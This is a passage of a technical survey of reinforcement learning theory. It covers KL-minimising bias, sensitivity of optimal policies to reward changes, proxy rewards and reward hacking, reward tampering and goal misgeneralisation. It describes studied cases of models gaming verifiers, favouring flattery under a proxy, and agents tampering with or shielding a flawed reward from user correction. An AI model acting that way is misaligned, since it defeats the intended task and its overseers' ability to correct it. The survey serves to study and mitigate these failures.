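In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated benchmarks.

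To study ties directly, they built a task from images of handwritten digits. The network has to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so every even digit is correct for a picture of a 4, and many policies get a perfect score. The KL divergence defined above, measured on this task, closely predicted how much the network forgot of another task, recognising clothing ($R^2 = 0.93$, where 1 is a perfect fit). Swapping the two policies in the formula, to give $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, improved the prediction slightly ($R^2 = 0.96$). In the language models, the swapped version predicted forgetting less well ($R^2 = 0.71$).

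Supervised fine-tuning can also keep the model close to the original. When Shenfeld and colleagues used labels that solve the task with the least possible change to the model, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The usual advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from training on the model's own answers, which are by definition ones it was already likely to give. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if the training answers come from recent versions of the model.

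Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if the reward is 0 or 1 and the set of possible policies meets certain conditions, training converges to the policy with a perfect score that has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a model gives correct answer X with probability 0.4, correct answer Y with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest perfect policy keeps X twice as likely as Y, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Sampling answers from the original model and keeping only the correct ones gives the same probabilities.

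Ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax table favours X over Y. The two answers have the same advantage, but the formula above multiplies the advantage by the answer's current probability, so X gets twice the push of Y and its lead grows for as long as training continues. The natural policy gradient pushes both equally and preserves the ratio. The theorem is best read as describing an idealised procedure in which the model repeatedly learns from its own successful answers. The starting policy matters under all of these methods, but they lead to different tied policies.

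*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) finds a related bias in a method that learns a policy alongside estimates of its returns. The method tends to produce optimal policies with high entropy, meaning more random ones, even though its objective doesn't reward randomness. This fits the KL result, because if the starting policy picks every action with equal probability, the closest optimal policy is also the most random one.

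### When a small change in reward changes the best action

So far the reward has been fixed. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu asks what happens to the optimal policy if the reward changes slightly, for example because developers retrain the model that computes it.

First, optimal values change smoothly. If two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ never differ by more than $\delta$, then

$$\max_{s,a} \big|Q^*_{R_1}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_2}(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

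An action's value is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best value available next, so the largest difference in value, $\Delta$, is at most $\delta + \gamma\Delta$. Rearranging gives the bound $\Delta \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, changing every reward by up to 0.01 changes each optimal value by at most 0.1.

Second, the best action is stable if it is clearly better than the alternatives. In the five-cell task, the smallest gap is in cell 5, where going left is worth 0.0729 more than going right. A change of $\delta$ can lower the value of going left by $10\delta$ and raise the value of going right by $10\delta$, so "always go left" stays the only policy that is optimal from every state as long as $\delta$ is below about 0.0036.

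Third, when actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can leave only one of them optimal. Xu proves this by slightly raising the value of one tied action and working backwards to a reward that produces the new values. To stay optimal, a policy that had divided its probability equally among $m$ tied actions must then move $(m-1)/m$ of it to the action whose value was raised. Exact ties are also impossible to confirm from data. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) gives an example in which the choice between two policies depends on one unknown number, and no statistical test can establish that the number is exactly zero.

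As a remedy, Xu adds an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes future bonuses. This policy changes smoothly with the reward. The largest possible shift in probability is $\delta/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$, so a stronger bonus makes the policy more stable.

A one-step choice between actions $a$ and $b$ illustrates both the jump and the downside of removing it. The table gives the optimal policy's probability of choosing $b$.

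| Reward for $b$ minus reward for $a$ | No entropy bonus | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | Below 0.001 | 0.269 |
| −0.001 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Above 0.999 | 0.731 |

Without the bonus, a change of 0.002 in the reward reverses the choice completely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same change shifts the probability of choosing each action by only half a percentage point. But when the gap is 0.1, the policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ also chooses the worse action 27% of the time, which lowers its expected reward by 0.027. The weaker bonus avoids most of that loss, but makes the probabilities more sensitive to changes in reward near the tie.

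The jump barely lowers the return, because the two actions have nearly the same value. It matters when they differ in ways that the reward doesn't measure, such as whether an answer is honest or how long it is. Xu suggests that developers can exploit this by adding a small reward that breaks ties in favour of the behaviour they want. One of Xu's examples is a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses a requested length. However, the penalty for missing by 1,000 tokens is 0.3, and the reward for being correct is 1, so this penalty can do more than break ties.

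Xu's theory also leaves out the ties this section began with, where training doesn't determine what the agent would do in states it never visits. Xu defines an optimal policy as one that chooses a best action in every state, visited or not. Ties can then arise only between equally good actions, so the five-cell task has no ties, even if every episode starts in cell 3.

### Do trained policies jump as well?

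Xu looked for jumps in practice by training a 72-billion-parameter model of images and text on safety, human values and general task prompts, each with its own reward model. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large differences on safety and values benchmarks that were unlike the training data. In a separate comparison, removing about 200 ambiguous prompts also changed the results considerably.

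These results show that the outcome was sensitive to the training setup, but they are weak evidence for jumps at ties. Xu doesn't measure how much the rewards changed or whether the affected answers were tied before the change. The comparison also has no repeated runs with identical settings, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Xu acknowledges that the theory concerns optimal policies, doesn't cover the effects of noise in training, and hasn't yet been tested systematically.

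Conclusions about optimal policies can fail for trained policies even in a simple case. In the earlier one-step choice, if $b$ is worth 0.001 more than $a$, the only optimal policy is always to choose $b$. But a softmax policy that starts with equal probabilities and is trained by exact gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 chooses $b$ only 51% of the time after 1,000 updates, and takes about 540,000 updates to reach 99%. If $b$ were instead worth 0.001 less than $a$, the optimal policy would switch to always choosing $a$, while the trained policy would still choose $b$ 49% of the time after 1,000 updates.

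Some algorithms can bring the jump back. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. Its common form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1 and four score 1.001. They differ from the average by −0.0005 and 0.0005, but the division turns these into −1 and 1, the same values as if four answers had been wrong and four right. Xu's experiments used group normalisation with eight answers per prompt, so this may have contributed to their sensitivity. If the group also contains a wrong answer with a score of 0, the standard deviation is much larger and the small difference has little effect.

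Training can also miss the optimal policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies a model that can give a very good answer or a mediocre one. For some starting policies and some ways of representing the answers, the average reward never exceeds the mediocre answer's reward, even with exact gradients and unlimited training. Other parameter settings would give the very good answer with probability close to 1, but gradient ascent doesn't reach them from those starting policies.

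## Which policies does training select when the reward is flawed?

In the earlier sections, the reward correctly described the task. In practice it is often a proxy reward, a stand-in for a true reward that designers can't fully write down or measure. Some errors in a proxy do no harm, while others make the policy with the highest proxy return one of the worst by the true reward.

### How a small error can reverse the best policy

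In the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses a three-state MDP to show how small such an error can be. The goal state gives a large reward $M$. To reach it, the agent must pass through an instrumental state, which is useful only for reaching the goal and gives a reward of $-1$ per step. The agent usually spends most of its time in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.

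| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Instrumental state with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental | −1 | Goal state | No change |
| Goal | $M$ | Common state | Common state |

The example scores policies by their average reward per step over the long run, rather than by discounted return. A policy that always moves spends an average of $1/\epsilon$ steps in the common state on each round trip, plus one step in each of the other two. It earns $M - 1$ per trip, so its average reward is

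$$\frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon + 2}.$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a trip takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, the highest rate any policy can achieve. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except in the instrumental state, where it pays $b$. Staying there earns $b$ per step, while always moving earns $(M+b)/(1/\epsilon+2)$. Staying is better if

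$$b > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.99. If the proxy pays 1 in the instrumental state instead of charging 1, the optimal policy stops there for good and earns the lowest possible true reward. An error of 2 points is enough, in a task where the goal pays 100. (Van Roy sets $b$ to $M/20$, which changes the optimal policy only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/19. The accompanying diagram uses $\epsilon = 1/15$, for which $b$ has to exceed $M/16$.)

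The optimal policy jumps here, as in the cases Xu studies. At the threshold, the two policies earn equal proxy reward, but their true rewards differ greatly. The instrumental state scores higher under the proxy because the agent can collect its small reward on every step, while returning to the goal state takes about a hundred steps.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the source of the example, explains how such errors can arise when developers learn a reward from human choices. Developers commonly show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which clip they prefer, and fit a reward to the answers, assuming that people care only about what happens within each clip. But people also tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position.

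Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way, then with unlimited data and enough variety in the comparisons, the fitted reward equals each state's value plus a constant. A state's value is the future reward expected from it, compared with the long-run average. In the three-state task, the instrumental state's value is almost as high as the goal's because the goal comes next. With the numbers above, a proxy that combines 97.9% true reward with 2.1% value already makes the optimal policy stop too early.

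Agents trained on a learned reward behaved much like this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. They stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues mention a classic remedy by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which is to reward progress instead of position. If moving to a better state earns a bonus and moving back incurs an equal penalty, the bonuses and penalties cancel over any round trip, and standing still earns nothing.

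### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could make behaviour worse. Write $J_1$ for the true return and $J_2$ for the proxy return. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_1(\pi') < J_1(\pi).$$

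A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. This is always the case if the proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does (the rewards are equivalent) or gives every policy the same return (the proxy is trivial).

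For example, a robot might choose which of three rooms to clean, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot's choices are deterministic. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

The unhackable proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, gets an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but halves the true return.

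Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, with visitation frequencies as the weights. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visitation frequencies. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, and each nontrivial reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be arrows of length 1 in those directions for the true reward and the proxy, with an angle $\theta$ between them. From any point inside the region, take a small step in the direction $u_2 - u_1$. The proxy return changes in proportion to

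$$u_2 \cdot (u_2 - u_1) = 1 - \cos\theta,$$

and the true return changes in proportion to

$$u_1 \cdot (u_2 - u_1) = -(1 - \cos\theta).$$

If the directions differ, $1 - \cos\theta$ is positive, so the step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Because the region is solid, some policy has the new frequencies. The argument fails only if the directions are identical, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one reward is trivial and has no direction.

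The argument works on any small solid patch of the region, so the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem's conclusion can fail for a finite set of policies because the policies are separate points, and the harmful step may not lead to any of them. An unhackable proxy for such a set can be found by gradually rotating the direction of the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. The rotated reward no longer distinguishes those two policies but reverses no ranking, so it is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visitation frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank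 the policies in their order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equally.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. However, policy gradient methods train stochastic policies, so a proxy reward that is unhackable for deterministic policies can still mislead these methods.

Hackability is a weak warning, because a proxy reward counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, and training may never move between those two. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking". They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, yet its proxy reward counts as hackable if it ignores that outcome.

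*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the definition too restrictive and defines hacking relative to a reference policy instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The three-state example also meets this definition if the reference policy always moves, since that policy earns a true reward of 0.97 per step and the proxy's optimal policy earns −1.

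### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later.

Suppose that in each episode an assistant answers one factual question and comments on one piece of the user's work. Let $x$ be the probability that the factual answer is correct and $y$ the probability that the comment is flattery. The proxy pays 2 for a correct answer and 1 for flattery, while the true reward pays 2 for a correct answer and charges 1 for flattery. The returns are

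$$J_2 = 2x + y, \qquad J_1 = 2x - y.$$

The possible policies fill a square, with $x$ and $y$ each between 0 and 1. Training starts at the centre, where the true return is 0.5.

The steepest route up the proxy raises $x$ twice as fast as $y$. It reaches the edge of the square at $x = 1$ and $y = 0.75$, where the true return is 1.25. From there $x$ can't rise further, so only more flattery raises the proxy. The route follows the edge to the corner at $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the true return falls to 1.

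In any finite MDP, the policies' visitation frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have many dimensions. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, steepest ascent on the proxy return from inside the polytope raises both returns at first. When the ascent reaches a side, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. Each further turn adds to this risk, as does a larger angle between the rewards.

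Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$. A direction is certain to be safe only if it lies within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction, because then even the least favourable true reward doesn't fall. Let $\eta_i$ be the visitation frequencies of the $i$th policy in training, without the scaling factor $1-\gamma$, and let $r_2$ be the part of the proxy reward that affects how it ranks policies. Training should stop at the first policy for which

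$$\frac{J_2(\pi_{i+1}) - J_2(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert r_2 \rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees, so $\sin\theta$ is 0.8. The gain is $1.00\,\lVert r_2 \rVert$ on the way to the edge and $0.45\,\lVert r_2 \rVert$ along it. The rule therefore stops training at the edge, where the true return is highest. If users truly benefited from flattery, the rule with the same bound on the angle would still stop there and lose some true return.

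The researchers tested the theory on grids, trees and random MDPs with randomly drawn rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer's bound on the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

These experiments computed policies by exact planning, with a setting that controlled how strongly to optimise. Learning algorithms may pass through different policies during training. In the flattery example, with very small steps, the natural policy gradient reaches a peak true return of about 1.09, while ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax table reaches only about 1.01. Both returns then fall towards 1. Under both algorithms, progress on factual answers slows as $x$ nears 1, which leaves time for flattery to increase. The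 proxy's optimal policy is the same in each case, but the algorithm determines how far the true return falls and how much stopping early can gain.

### When the agent can change its own reward

So far the agent could exploit the reward function but not alter it. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward, for example by editing the reward program or manipulating the feedback that updates it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models one form of tampering with a parameter $\Theta_t$, which specifies the reward function at step $t$ and which both the agent and the user can alter. The recorded reward is $R(s_t; \Theta_t)$, while the intended reward is $R(s_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stays fixed.

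In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

A standard agent at step $k$ maximises the reward that the system will record:

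$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \Theta_t).$$

An alternative is to judge all future states by the present reward function:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \Theta_k).$$

A later change to the settings no longer directly raises a plan's score. It can still matter indirectly, because the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in use. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on whether it takes this effect into account.

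| Agent | Assumption about its later actions | Optimal behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises recorded reward | They will maximise recorded reward | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Judges by its present reward function and anticipates changes | They will follow the reward function in use at the time | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Judges by its present reward function and ignores changes | They will follow the present reward function | Leaves the settings alone, lets the user correct them and collects diamonds |

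The agent that anticipates changes doesn't tamper to get easy reward, but it protects a mistaken reward function from correction. The agent that ignores changes has no incentive to protect the reward function or alter it. Everitt and colleagues derive this result by assuming that the reward function's settings don't directly affect the rest of the world and that the score of a future state doesn't depend on the settings in use at that time. The first assumption fails if, for instance, people can inspect the settings and will cooperate only with an agent whose reward function they like.

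Another possible agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. It would visit the user as soon as possible if it knew the corrections were trustworthy. But it needs an accurate model of how people's feedback relates to what they want, and it could ignore valid corrections if that model were wrong.

These results describe agents that plan optimally for a given objective, whereas ordinary policy gradient training updates a policy based on recorded reward. If the policy tampers during training and the recorded reward rises, the update makes tampering more likely, whether or not reward is the policy's objective. If it never tampers during training, the updates don't directly reinforce tampering, even if tampering would yield the highest return.

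### Screening experiences before learning from them

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the idea of judging the future by present rewards to learning itself. Their method, MCVL, works with algorithms that store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly. When an experience brings a reward that differs from what the learner predicted, MCVL takes three steps:

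1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs the two resulting policies and scores them with the learner's current estimates of reward and future return.
3. It stores the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

For a run of $n$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n \hat{Q}(s_n, a_n),$$

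where $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{Q}$ are the learner's current estimates, held fixed during the comparison. If the average score is always within some error $e$ of the policy's true return, then accepting an experience lowers the true return of the forecast policy by at most $2e$. The learner also needs a starting set of experiences without hacking, since it would otherwise have no way to distinguish a hack from real progress.

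The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

| Task | Flaw in the training reward |
|---|---|
| Move a box upwards | Pressing a cell at the bottom pays 5 |
| Reach a goal without a forbidden shortcut | The penalty for the shortcut applies only when a supervisor is present |
| Water tomatoes | Stepping into a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
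| Collect diamonds and avoid rocks | A switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | Holding the arm in a certain small region pays 50 |
| Walk with a four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed triggers a bonus, as if a sensor had failed |
| Run with a two-legged robot | Running fast with the front end low triggers a similar bonus |

Over ten runs per task, standard learners exploited these flaws, while MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as a learner trained on the true reward. On the box task, 300 steps of initial training without the flaw were enough for all ten MCVL runs to avoid hacking. When this initial training was skipped, MCVL did no better than the standard learner. Screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

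A simpler method did nearly as well as MCVL. Opryshko and colleagues estimated the reward from the initial data, froze that estimate and trained on it without screening. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The simpler method failed on the shortcut task, where MCVL succeeded, and on the tomato task, where the comparison is unfair because MCVL had a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The clearest evidence that screening helps therefore comes from the shortcut task alone.

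MCVL can't correct a flaw in its initial reward estimate. In a boat-racing game, the reward included points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. If the initial estimate values those points, MCVL won't screen out the experiences that lead to circling. It would have the same problem in Van Roy's three-state task if the initial estimate gave too much reward to the instrumental state.

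### Reward hacking in language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides whether a language model's answer earns the reward. For code, the check is usually a set of tests, and some wrong programs pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and main analyses. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one condition and from a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

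The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks scored with the larger test set, the model trained with strong tests beat the one trained with weak tests by only 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. An audit of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Such programs made up a steady share of the model's answers from the first steps of training, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before training.

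The weak tests are a hackable reward by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But so is almost any test set, and the definition doesn't predict how much harm training will do. The geometric theory allows for a fall in true performance but doesn't require one, and none appeared here.

The idealised result about staying close to the starting policy fits better. In the earlier example, training kept answer X twice as likely as answer Y. If Y is wrong but passes the tests, a third of the accepted answers are wrong both before and after training, while the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.40 to 0.67. This would explain why the reward overstated the model's ability even though the share of accepted programs that were wrong did not grow.

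Other experiments have found that training does produce reward hacking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find a general rule behind labelled examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the label of each example instead, which satisfied the checker. Models without such training, including GPT-4.5, didn't do this. In controlled training, models learned the shortcut when the checker tested only the labels, and a stricter checker eliminated it.

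Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation for the disagreement. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication questions, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per question. The questions share the network's weights, so training on one question affects the answers to others. A given wrong answer becomes more likely through training on questions where the checker accepts it, and less likely through training on the rest. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question. It averaged 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on every question, though runs differed widely, and a larger step size raised it much further. When each question had its own parameters, the share no longer rose with the number of questions that had the same accepted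 wrong answer.

The way a network shares weights between questions could explain why a bug specific to one program doesn't spread while a trick that works on every puzzle does. Neither the definition of hackability nor the polytope captures this difference, because both describe policies only by their behaviour.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the point at which rising reward starts to reduce correctness. Let $p$ be the probability that the checker accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that the probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change, correctness falls when

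$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}.$$

If the acceptance rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 0.2 to 0.4, correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In one experiment, a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

They also prove that no one can detect this from the training record alone, because the record would contain the same prompts, answers and rewards if the correct answers and the accepted wrong answers swapped roles. Any reliable safeguard therefore needs information from outside the reward, such as the bound on the angle in early stopping or the hack-free data in MCVL. Moya and colleagues used audits to check whether some of the accepted answers were correct. A correction based on those audits reversed the decline in the language model's correctness.

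## Why can a policy trained on the correct reward pursue a different goal?

The failures in the previous section began with a flaw in the reward, but a policy can also fail when the reward is correct. This can happen if training rarely or never includes situations where the intended goal and some other goal require different behaviour.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring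 the coin.

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The policy stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it pursues an unintended goal, so it earns little reward. In reward hacking, by contrast, the policy earns high reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and also uses CoinRun as its example.

The share of coins collected can hide the fact that an agent is pursuing a different goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin was placed at random. But a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay on its route. The trained agent's small advantage could just come from being better at staying alive.

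Langosco and colleagues also give a test for whether a failing policy is pursuing a goal. They compare two explanations of its behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. In a small grid world, one policy went to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

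One training run can produce two different proxy goals. The CoinRun agent learned a policy together with a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's updates. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The policy's behaviour therefore fits the goal "move right" rather than the critic's apparent goal, "reach the wall".

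Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

### Levels where two goals conflict

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this kind of case by treating an underspecified MDP as a family of MDPs with the same states and actions. Each member of the family, called a level and written $\theta$, has its own initial state distribution and transition function. In CoinRun, a level specifies the terrain and the position of the coin. The policy can observe which level it is in.

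A level distribution $\Lambda$ gives the probability of each level. A policy's expected return over the distribution is the average of its expected returns in the levels:

$$V(\pi; \Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[V(\pi; \theta)\big].$$

Regret averages over levels in the same way. For a given true goal and proxy goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two kinds of level:

- **Non-distinguishing:** every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
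- **$C$-distinguishing:** some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than $C$.

Suppose the cheese in the five-cell task can be in cell 1 or cell 5, and the agent always starts in cell 3. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach cell 1. If the cheese is in cell 1, the level is non-distinguishing, because both goals require going left. If it is in cell 5, an agent can satisfy the proxy goal perfectly by going to cell 1 and staying there, which earns a true return of 0 instead of 0.9. This level is therefore $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.9.

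The definition requires only that some proxy-optimal policy does badly, because other proxy-optimal policies may not do badly. For example, an agent that remembered reaching cell 1 could then turn around and collect the cheese in cell 5 without doing any worse on the proxy goal.

Goal misgeneralisation becomes a risk when distinguishing levels make up a smaller share of training levels, $\alpha$, than of deployment levels, $\beta$. The main concern is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

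### Why ordinary training permits the proxy goal

Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest expected return over a fixed distribution of levels. Real training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so suppose training can produce any policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of that maximum. Suppose also that rewards are scaled so that all returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return there.

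The proof builds such a policy one level at a time:

1. In each distinguishing level, choose a proxy-optimal policy that falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. The definition guarantees that one exists.
2. In every other level, choose any proxy-optimal policy. By definition, it is also optimal for the true goal.
3. In training, the combined policy loses return only in distinguishing levels, which have a total probability of $\alpha$. It can lose at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$.
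4. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

The table applies this to the five cells, with the cheese in cell 5 in 1% of training levels and in every deployment level.

| Policy | Regret in training | Regret in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| Go left if the cheese is in cell 1, otherwise toss a coin at each step | 0.004 | 0.43 |

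"Always go left" earns 0.891 in training, only 0.009 below the best possible, but earns nothing in deployment.

The coin-tossing policy also passes the test, although it is incompetent in the rare level rather than competent at the wrong goal. When $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy can do anything in the distinguishing levels and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, as long as it is optimal in the others. The theorem therefore shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but gives no reason to expect it rather than correct behaviour or incompetence.

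For the same reason, a few more distinguishing levels can make a big difference. If a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing and a policy's average loss over all levels is at most $\varepsilon$, its average loss on the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.009$, that limit is 0.9 when 1% of levels are distinguishing and 0.09 when 10% are. Training for longer can also help if it lowers $\varepsilon$.

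### Training against the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective called minimax expected regret, based on a decision rule that Leonard Savage described in 1951. For each policy, an adversary chooses the level distribution that gives it the highest regret. Training then looks for the policy whose highest regret is lowest. A policy $\pi$ solves this problem to within $\varepsilon$ if

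$$\max_{\Lambda} \text{Regret}(\pi; \Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} \text{Regret}(\pi'; \Lambda) + \varepsilon.$$

They prove that any such policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in any deployment distribution that contains only levels the adversary could have chosen. Because a policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them. The minimum on the right is therefore 0, and the highest regret of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Its regret in deployment can't exceed its highest regret, so it is also at most $\varepsilon$.

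In the five-cell task, the adversary would respond to "always go left" by putting the cheese in cell 5, where that policy's regret is 0.9. Nobody has to know in advance that "reach cell 1" is the likely proxy goal. Conversely, any policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every level distribution solves the minimax problem to within $\varepsilon$.

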